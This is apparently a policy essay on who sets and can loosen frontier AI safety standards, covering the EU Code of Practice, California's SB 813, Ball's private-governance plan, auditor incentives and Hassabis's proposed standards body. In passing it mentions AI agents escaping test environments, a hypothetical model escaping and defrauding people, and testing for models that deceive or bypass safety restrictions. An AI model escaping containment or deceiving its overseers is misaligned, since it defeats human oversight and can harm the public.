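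Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government's AI Safety Institute, not the regulator, would assess the models. A parliamentary committee has since recommended embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory incident reports to penalise the companies that made them, though regulators could still investigate independently. That should encourage companies to report early, but could make it harder to punish a company that admits a serious breach.

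### Expertise, speed and political control

Information Age quotes the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, questioning whether Australia's plan provides for skilled testers: "Where are those people in the plan?" The MAX case shows why this matters, since 45 officials could not closely follow the work of 1,500 company engineers. Yet an FAA engineer who had seen the ten-second simulator result would have understood that it exposed a problem with MCAS. A duty to disclose such results, backed by access to the developer's records, could make up for part of the gap in expertise.

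According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a select committee of British MPs wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, the AI Security Institute to supply evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the limits, with the power to delay or prohibit a release. This would let the institute's testers stay out of political decisions, but ministers could also loosen the limits for a company they wanted to attract.

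Speed is a harder problem. The FAA took from July 2009 to November 2010 to turn its proposal on cockpit alerts into a final rule, and it certified the MAX about five years after Boeing applied. Both timetables would be too slow for AI models that developers replace within months. Amodei also describes legislatures as very slow. But an agency can stop a product much faster than it can rewrite a rule. The FAA can order urgent repairs or ground a fleet without first taking comments. An AI agency could likewise issue quick temporary orders against a dangerous model and use a slower public process for any change that loosens the standard.

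The greatest objection to an FAA-style agency is political control. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls days after their launch. TechCentral reports that Anthropic had to disable both worldwide and restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or playbook. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the government could now use such orders against any company that "becomes inconvenient". An FAA-style agency would not remove that danger unless Congress also limited the export-control powers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body under government supervision, but that would also leave those powers in place.

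The FAA has faced pressure of its own. Its administrator has a five-year term, but Michael Whitaker left after about fifteen months, on the day President Trump took office in January 2025. Elon Musk, a Trump ally, had called for Whitaker to resign. The FAA had proposed fining Musk's company SpaceX. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals means Congress probably could not protect the head of a similar AI agency from being fired.

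Anthropic suggests limiting the agency to the listed violations and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike and to go to court for remedies. These limits would help a developer that the government had singled out. They would do much less for the public if the agency ignored a dangerous model made by a favoured company, because American courts seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. Other countries could still act. When the FAA was slow to ground the MAX, China and many other states closed their airspace to it. An Australian regulator with its own testers and penalties could likewise keep a model out of its market after the US government had allowed it.

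## The European Union's code of practice and technical standards

The European Union already has a regulator that can keep a frontier model out of its market. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a common text that no developer can amend alone, and in the safety framework that each signatory writes under it. A signatory can still rewrite its own framework without anyone else's consent.

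### Who wrote and signed the Code

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead four working groups. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025). The nine include Markus Anderljung, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Marta Ziosi, who worked with Roberts to interview standards experts.

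The Commission calls the drafting of the code a multi-stakeholder process. About a thousand participants, from developers to civil-society groups, could comment on successive drafts over nine months, but no group had a vote, and the experts decided what to do with the comments. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that a suggestion accepted at that stage might not appear in the final text.

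Developers also had their own workshops with the experts, on the grounds that they would have to follow the result. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that this gave companies privileged access. Drafters need to know whether a test is practical, but a company that can explain its objections in a small meeting has an advantage over a charity whose written comments are among hundreds.

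The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. According to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), 26 companies signed at the start and Meta refused. The current list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

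A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and prove its compliance some other way. Signing reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty, though the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer therefore gains less by leaving than it would if the Code were the only source of its duties.

### Who can change the Code

The Act requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code. It sets no voting threshold for amendments and names no group that must consent to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who wrote the chapter asked the Commission to add a proper procedure. They suggested regular reviews, such as every two years, with input from independent experts and other stakeholders. Emergency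 updates could take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases".

In practice, the Commission controls the Code. It chose the drafters and, with the AI Board, judges whether the text is adequate. This protects the Code from any one developer, but public-interest groups would have no vote if the Commission came under pressure to loosen it.

The AI Office also has much of the power to interpret the chapter, since signatories agree to read it in accordance with the Office's guidance. The Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to help apply the Code consistently. Questions such as what counts as an "appropriate" safeguard will probably come up there. Regular meetings between the regulator and the companies are a sensible way to settle them, but it would be important to publish the answers, as the ASME letter about boiler cut-offs showed.

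### When a developer changes its own framework

A signatory's framework must describe how the company will update it and who has to approve an update. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. The version number alone would be an improvement, because Zhu found nine cases in which developers had changed a file's text but kept the same address or version label.

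The developer must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of the update being "confirmed", which Samwald and colleagues define as having received the approvals that the applicable governance procedures require. These are usually the company's own procedures. The Office therefore learns of the change after the company has made it, and the Code gives the Office no power to refuse it.

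Suppose a developer's board approves a framework without safeguard S on a Monday. The new text can apply that day, but the Office need not see it until the following Monday, and the developer could release a model in between. By release, the developer would normally owe the Office a separate report justifying its view that the model's risks were acceptable. The Office can let a developer acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer provides an interim report.

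Outsiders may see less than the Office does, because a signatory has to publish a summary of its framework and of any updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. xAI, which published no account of its four earlier revisions, could satisfy the changelog rule by sending its explanation only to the Office. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring publication, but it gives companies thirty days to publish.

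The Code also limits what a new framework can contain. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must define measurable levels, including at least one that its model has not reached, and add a safety margin. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must review its framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

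A signatory could not simply delete capability C, since biological weapons are among the four risks. But it chooses test T, sets the pass mark and decides what level of risk is acceptable, as long as it can justify those choices. The Code resembles the best arrangement in Amador and colleagues' savings model, which sets a minimum and allows discretion above it, except that the Code's minimum depends on words such as "appropriate".

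The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods, so its minimum standard rises as research improves. It defines the state of the art as going beyond "best practice", and best practice as whatever developers of these models accept as best. Developers could lower the best-practice benchmark if they all relaxed their methods together, although independent research would still count towards the state of the art.

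The Code's checks on developers are stronger than those in most voluntary frameworks. Signatories must normally use qualified external evaluators who do not depend on them financially, and must give those evaluators enough access and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer that searched early and found no qualified evaluators can proceed without them, but it must account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

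### The Commission's powers since August 2026

If a developer weakens its framework and this puts it in breach of its legal duties under the Act, the Commission can act against the change. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

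The Act also gives the Commission a way to stop developers' unilateral changes. Before ordering a measure, the AI Office can open a dialogue in which the developer offers specific commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding by formal decision. If a developer offered to keep safeguard S and the Commission made that commitment binding, the company could no longer drop S by editing its framework. Each decision would cover only one developer and would come only after the Office had identified a problem.

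So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered security, external testing and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

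Incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments made the questions more pointed. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said investigations were a possible next step.

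Those reported questions concerned incidents, testing and monitoring, so they don't show how the Office would respond to a developer that weakened its framework. The admission about the press is a bad sign, because a subtle change in a long document is harder to notice than a cyberattack. The Code's drafters had asked in 2025 for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, assuming that only 5 to 15 developers would fall under the systemic-risk rules.

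A legal dispute could narrow the powers further. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who answered that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The company could contest that reading in court. The Code is broader, since signatories also promise to manage risks during development. A developer that followed the Code would therefore have duties during testing even if the lawyers were right about the Act.

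### Clauses about other developers' models

The Code has no general rival-adjustment clause like OpenAI's, but it lets a signatory take other models into account in two ways.

The first concerns theft. A signatory need not meet the Code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. But the downloadable model can come from a company that hasn't signed the Code. If such a company published a very powerful model, any signatory with a weaker one could drop those protections for it. The exemption also refers to capabilities in general, and a model that is weaker overall might still be better at one dangerous task. Duties to prevent misuse, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, still apply.

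The second is a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must not create a materially different danger. A signatory can then skip external evaluation of the risk in question and some of the reporting. The signatory can use another company's model as the reference only if it has all the information it would need to assess that model fully, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces).

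The reference model must usually have passed a full risk assessment. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can qualify without one, provided there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. This is a much safer comparison than OpenAI's because a rival's careless release does not allow a signatory to relax its own precautions.

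The Code does not expressly forbid a signatory from including a clause like OpenAI's in its own framework. The signatory would have to justify the clause as part of its criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office would have to decide whether a risk becomes acceptable because someone else has already created it.

### Harmonised standards

Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a bridge until harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models exist. Private standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Signing the Code does not give a company this presumption of conformity.

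In May 2023 the Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The request covered "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, not frontier models as such. Experts from national delegations draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. The drafts go out for public enquiry, the national standards bodies vote, and the Commission assesses each text before publishing a reference to it.

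The standards were due by April 2025. The draft on quality management was the first to reach public enquiry, at the end of October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC agreed to let standards skip the final vote if they passed the enquiry, and to have small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts. Skipping the vote saves months but removes one chance for members to object. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties, citing the missing standards among its reasons. Companies on a drafting committee could therefore gain from delay as well as from a weak text.

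Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies, and about one in ten came from civil society. Standards bodies usually respond to such criticism by saying that national delegations are open to all interested parties and work by consensus. EU law also reserves final decisions on requested standards for the national standards bodies of EU and associated countries, so a company cannot vote in its own name. This rule addresses concerns about voting better than concerns about drafting. Because countries hold the votes, the system has no equivalent of ANSI's cap on each interest group, and open membership does not help charities that lack the staff to attend.

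The procedure protects the public if a private committee later weakens a standard. The Official Journal refers to a particular edition of a standard, and a new edition brings no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a new reference. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, and the Commission can withdraw the reference. The EU's highest court held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so it can also interpret them.

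If CEN and CENELEC wrote a standard for frontier models, a committee with many company employees would take over the drafting from experts chosen by the Commission. The Commission could still veto the result, and the Act allows it to write the rules itself in some cases when standards are late or inadequate.

### The Paris Call

The Code and harmonised standards apply only within the EU's market. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a wider declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the ten companies that joined them: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profit organisations also signed.

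The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, accept responsibility for their part in the AI industry, and share information and early warnings. According to BetaKit, the companies also agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory.

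The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but neither country is among the six. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that even sympathetic governments may not want a single standard.

Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* points out that the Call has no penalties or binding deadlines and creates no international authority that could order a company to suspend a model. The Call's announced terms also don't specify who would write the common framework, settle disputes about its meaning or amend it. New signatories can join at any time, but they would be promising to develop a standard, and each company would still decide for itself when a system had gone wrong badly enough to be shut down.

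## Private standard-setters licensed by a government

A government can license private bodies to write AI safety standards if it does not want to write them itself and does not trust developers to write their own. Developers apply to one of the licensed bodies for a certificate, and a public commission supervises the bodies. In 2026, California nearly gave such a commission its own standards, but legislators removed them from the bill about two weeks before the governor signed it.

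### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives a detailed version of the idea. He starts from tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. Suppose a criminal uses a model to defraud a thousand pensioners. They can sue the criminal, who has probably disappeared, but they might also sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. Ball thinks courts would handle the second claim badly. Judges and juries without particular expertise would write the first real AI standards through whatever cases happened to arise, and plaintiffs would pursue whichever company had the most money. He compares the developer to a telephone company, which victims cannot sue simply because a fraudster used its service.

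His plan protects developers from such claims if they accept outside standards. A legislature first creates a licensing commission. In the federal version, some seats go to officials with technical knowledge, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress and the president fill the rest, ideally with people from outside government. A state could give seats to its attorney general and the heads of its public research universities. The commission then licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and can show they are independent of the industry.

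Each licensed body publishes standards for safety and security. Developers don't have to join. A developer that wants a certificate applies to the body it prefers, and that body checks that the developer meets the standards and audits it once a year. Ball would regulate whole companies rather than individual models, because developers adjust their models almost weekly.

A certified developer would get a safe harbour, so nobody, including the pensioners, could sue it in tort for harm that someone else caused by misusing its model. It would remain liable for its own conduct, such as letting an internal model escape from a test and defraud people, and for breaking statutes on matters like civil rights. It would also lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball also offers weaker versions, such as one in which the safe harbour might end at $500 million of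 property damage. Above that, courts might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise.

The private body can revoke the safe harbour of a developer that stops meeting its standards. The commission reviews each body periodically and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring breaches. If it does, every developer the body certified loses its safe harbour.

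### How a developer could still get a weaker standard

Under this plan, no developer could edit the standard that binds it. The private body would write, amend and interpret the standard and check compliance, so it would have most of the powers over the invented clause about test T. The commission would have much less power over the text than the SEC has over FINRA's rules. Ball would deny the commission broad rulemaking authority, to guard against mission creep and political interference, so it could not add a missing safeguard itself. He also leaves the internal design of the private bodies open, with no guaranteed vote for users or public-interest groups.

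But if one body requires safeguard S and another does not, a developer could switch to the second before its next release, which has much the same effect as changing the standard unilaterally. A broker cannot do this, because FINRA has no competitors. The developer could also leave the system and accept the risk of lawsuits. Voluntary entry probably avoids most of the private nondelegation problem, but it means that the strictest standard binds only developers that choose it.

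Ball sees companies' ability to choose among private bodies as an advantage. He draws on a proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which companies compare private regulators on cost and efficiency and switch between them. Ball expects competition to keep costs down and to encourage new methods that a single regulator might never try, such as AI agents that monitor compliance automatically. Specialised bodies could also serve developers whose models anyone can download, since those models need different safeguards.

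He expects the bodies to recruit from AI companies. He suggests that staff might have to sell their shares, that recent industry employees might stay off the boards, and that the law might cap the proportion of staff with an industry background. The plan sets no rule on who pays the bodies, but developers presumably would pay them, since the bodies would compete on cost.

### Outcomes set by government, criteria set by verifiers

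Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, promotes a similar system and calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, government uses public feedback to set the outcomes, and each IVO writes technical criteria for judging whether a developer has achieved them. A model that meets the criteria earns a seal of approval, which it loses if it later falls below them. A state could add protection from lawsuits for models that pass. An IVO loses its licence if it does not stay independent of the industry.

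A government might decide, for example, that no released model should give an amateur substantial help in making a pathogen. An IVO would then choose test T, its pass mark and safeguard S. The public would have more say over the goal than under Ball's plan, but the choice of test can defeat the goal, much as Boeing's assumption about pilots defeated the purpose of the rule on catastrophic failures.

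Fathom also wants states to recognise one another's results, as they do with driving licences. This would spare developers up to fifty separate assessments, but it would also let them go to an IVO in the most permissive state and use its seal everywhere.

### How California's bill lost its standards

State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, closely resembled Ball's plan when it began in 2025. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official digests of the bill's successive versions. At first, the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have to present a plan for keeping risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control, at an acceptable level. Once designated, an organisation would certify models and withdraw certificates from those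 that no longer met its requirements. If someone sued over an injury, the court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Although the organisations were called "multistakeholder", the digests mention no rule dividing their votes among interest groups.

The bill's 5 January 2026 version, summarised in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), replaced the attorney general with a new state commission and the organisations with IVOs. It no longer included the presumption in favour of certified developers, which had been the main reward for taking part.

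In June the commission gained the power to write standards itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes two tiers: minimum standards would show whether a system met existing state law, and advanced standards would show whether it went substantially further. The commission would have seven members: one from a large AI business, one from a small AI business, an academic with experience in AI safety, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, an accountant, and the attorney general. Businesses would hold two of the seven seats, below ANSI's cap of one third. The commission was much closer to a multi-stakeholder body with power over standards than anything in Ball's plan.

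The governor would originally have appointed five of the seven members. Encode, an advocacy group, asked that the legislature share the appointments, and McNerney agreed to give one each to the Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee. The governor gained the right to appoint the accountant, which left him with four appointees. The draft set no special voting threshold, so those four could presumably have changed any standard by themselves.

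The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI, from healthcare to transport. It also objected that the bill was unclear about whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, which includes public notice, comments and court review. The second objection is stronger, and a safety advocate could have raised it too, because without that procedure the commission might have been able to loosen a standard at a single meeting.

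Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both tiers of standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed this in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. The Senate approved the amended text by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the private bodies | Who writes the standards | Effect in a lawsuit |
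|---|---|---|---|
| Early form, 2025 | Attorney general | Each private body | Court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | State commission | Each IVO, following a plan it submits to the commission | Presumption removed |
| July 2026 | State commission | State commission | An audit is relevant evidence |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody for developers; each IVO proposes its own methods | An audit is relevant evidence |

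### What survived

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency, part of the governor's administration, has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO is now an AI auditor that the agency recognises as an expert in assessing risk. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency designates the IVOs, but the law does not specify who appoints their directors or reserve any seats for users or public-interest groups.

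The independence rules are fairly loose. The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and whether its operations and management are independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result, but it can still expect a satisfied client to hire it again.

The agency must also convene working groups, which have to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups give input on identifying standards but cannot adopt them, and the agency reports their findings to the legislature.

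SB 813 therefore gives no body control over an AI safety standard for developers. The agency can revise its criteria for IVOs. An IVO can change its own methods, which it must summarize for the agency and the legislature each year. But the law does not require any developer to hire an IVO, so a developer could drop safeguard S without breaching it. Sen. Jerry McNerney's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary.

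A clause on lawsuits might give the law some force. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a standard "identified" through the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Business Software Alliance points out that the law does not specify who identifies a standard or how a court should decide whether it applies. It worries that companies will feel obliged to buy audits as a defence. The vagueness could also hurt victims, because a developer could present an audit under an easy standard and argue that it counted.

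### Whose standard the auditor applies

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. SB 813 defines these as audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor therefore checks compliance with requirements the legislature has set and does not write safety standards. The agency can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the register. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after an audit, but the ban mentioned in the final digest applies only during the audit.

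Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. State officials can see the full report, and the public gets a summary.

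The auditor thus applies the state's requirements, but the developer supplies most of the detail by writing the framework. If a developer deleted a safeguard from its framework in March and followed the revised version, the auditor could truthfully report in December that the developer had complied.

In June, Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) announced a federal proposal that would require more of the assessor. Under the draft, every large developer would have to hire its own federally licensed IVO. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to a fact sheet from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A framework without safeguard S could fail that test even if the developer followed it perfectly. The two representatives have since introduced a bill covering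 the audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

### Choosing the most lenient certifier

When several licensed bodies compete for clients, a developer can pick the one that demands least. Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, show how this can go wrong. In 1975 the SEC began officially recognising certain agencies, and many rules for banks and investment funds came to depend on their ratings, much as the safe harbour would depend on a certificate. The company issuing a bond chose and paid the agency that rated it.

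Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and could take their business to whichever rating agency offered the highest rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Leniency does not explain all of those downgrades, since a nationwide fall in house prices would have surprised many honest analysts too.

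Research on corporate bonds separates the causes better. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's gave higher ratings on average while it alone charged issuers. Once S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well, the opposite of what Ball hopes competition will do.

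Ball anticipated the danger and relies on the threat of revocation to prevent it. If a lax body certifies companies A and B, and B's model causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the body's licence, and A loses its safe harbour along with B. A therefore has a reason to avoid a body known for leniency. Bond issuers had much less reason to avoid lenient rating agencies, because they had usually sold their bonds long before any downgrade.

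How well this works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose the lenient body saves A $50 million a year and losing the safe harbour would cost it $1 billion. A does better with the lenient body unless it expects at least a 5 percent chance of revocation each year. The loss might be far smaller if A could soon get a certificate from another body. Ball does not specify whether developers would also lose protection for harms that had already happened. If they did, the threat would be much stronger.

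The history of the credit rating agencies suggests that regulators seldom revoke a license. Congress gave the SEC explicit power in 2006 to revoke an agency's registration, but none of the three largest agencies lost theirs after the 2008 crash. In 2013 the SEC barred Egan-Jones, a small agency paid mainly by investors, from giving official ratings to certain securities for at least 18 months, because of false statements in an application. In 2015 it barred S&P from rating one kind of commercial mortgage security for a year. Revoking the registration of Moody's or S&P would have disrupted the banks and funds that relied on its ratings.

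An AI commission would face the same difficulty, because revoking the largest body's licence would expose careful developers to lawsuits along with careless ones. Ball himself calls the penalty a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct. A commission that could also fine a body, or stop it from taking new clients, would have penalties it could use more often. Even then, a lenient version of test T might go unnoticed until someone had used the model to cause a disaster.

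### Taking payment and choice away from the developer

Assessors would have less reason to please developers if developers did not pay them directly. Anthropic's proposal for an AI agency included both a common fund to pay assessors and random assignment of assessors to developers. Random assignment matters as much as the funding, because if developers still chose their assessors, a strict one could get no work.

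*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tried both changes together. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some of the 473 plants in the sample, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their emissions.

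This is encouraging, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of the pooled money from the effects of the random assignment and the rechecks. Measuring a chimney's emissions again is also easier than checking a judgement about whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen. An AI scheme would need to keep test records good enough for a second team to repeat the work.

Assigning credit rating agencies to issuers has met political resistance. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board, rather than the issuer, choose the agency that first rated a new mortgage security or similar product. The final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC did not later adopt the system.

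### A single audit standards board

Manheim and colleagues would remove the choice of standard. They argue that having more and more inconsistent audit standards is actively harmful, and that a single board should develop the methods and keep them up to date. If every auditor had to use the board's version of test T, a developer could not get an easier test by changing auditors.

Even under a common standard, an AI company could look for a lenient auditor. American companies have had a similar choice since 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for their financial audits and inspect the audit firms. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The board's staff found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46 percent of the audits reviewed in 2023. The staff pick many of the riskier audits, so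 the overall rate is probably lower, but a common standard does not make auditors careful by itself. An AI audit board would work better if it also assigned the auditors.

Ball's case for experimentation is a reason not to give one board control of everything. As a compromise, the board could set a minimum test and minimum safeguards, while licensed bodies competed to offer stricter standards or cheaper ways of proving compliance. A developer that changed bodies would still have to meet the minimum. Developers that wanted a weaker minimum would have to persuade the board, and would probably lobby it as hard as technology companies lobbied FASB over stock options. SB 813 also had two tiers in June, although its lower tier only measured compliance with existing law.

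## The standards body that AI companies planned in 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private standards body while California's legislators were removing the standards from SB 813. The original idea was an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision, but by late September 2026 the companies reportedly planned to launch it without government oversight. They appear not to have published any rules that would stop a member from loosening a standard on its own.

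### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a supervised standards body for frontier AI on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would set it up along the lines of FINRA, with a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Industry would probably provide most of the funding. Hassabis argued that the body would need a lot of money to hire world-class staff and pay for the computing power used in large-scale testing.

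The body would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and threshold scores. A developer whose model reached the thresholds would share it for review up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, as well as signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safety restrictions.

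Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market, whatever country it came from and whether or not people could download it. Less capable models, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt.

Under the "up to 30 days" wording, a developer could hand over a model a week before release and still comply. Even the full 30 days would be tight, because the EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, or about 28 calendar days. That would leave the body about two days to write up its findings and argue about them.

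Hassabis wants the body to revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. By comparison, FINRA took about 25 months to change one rule on bond trades. He wants the body to consult developers on the first tests, but eventually to write its own and keep them secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

He would also retire "saturated" tests, on which leading models already score near the top. That makes sense for tests that rank models, but tests of dangerous capability need more care. A near-perfect score on test T may mean that models now have capability C, which is when the clause should start to bind. It may also mean that T was too easy, as Anthropic concluded about its quick tests of biological knowledge. The body could allow for both possibilities by keeping T in force until it adopted a harder replacement.

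If the situation were serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". This is the largest power in the proposal, but Hassabis gives it half a sentence. He does not specify who would judge a slowdown necessary, what evidence they would need, or whether a developer could refuse.

### From a White House draft to a private plan

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of that report. The administration does not appear to have published the proposal.

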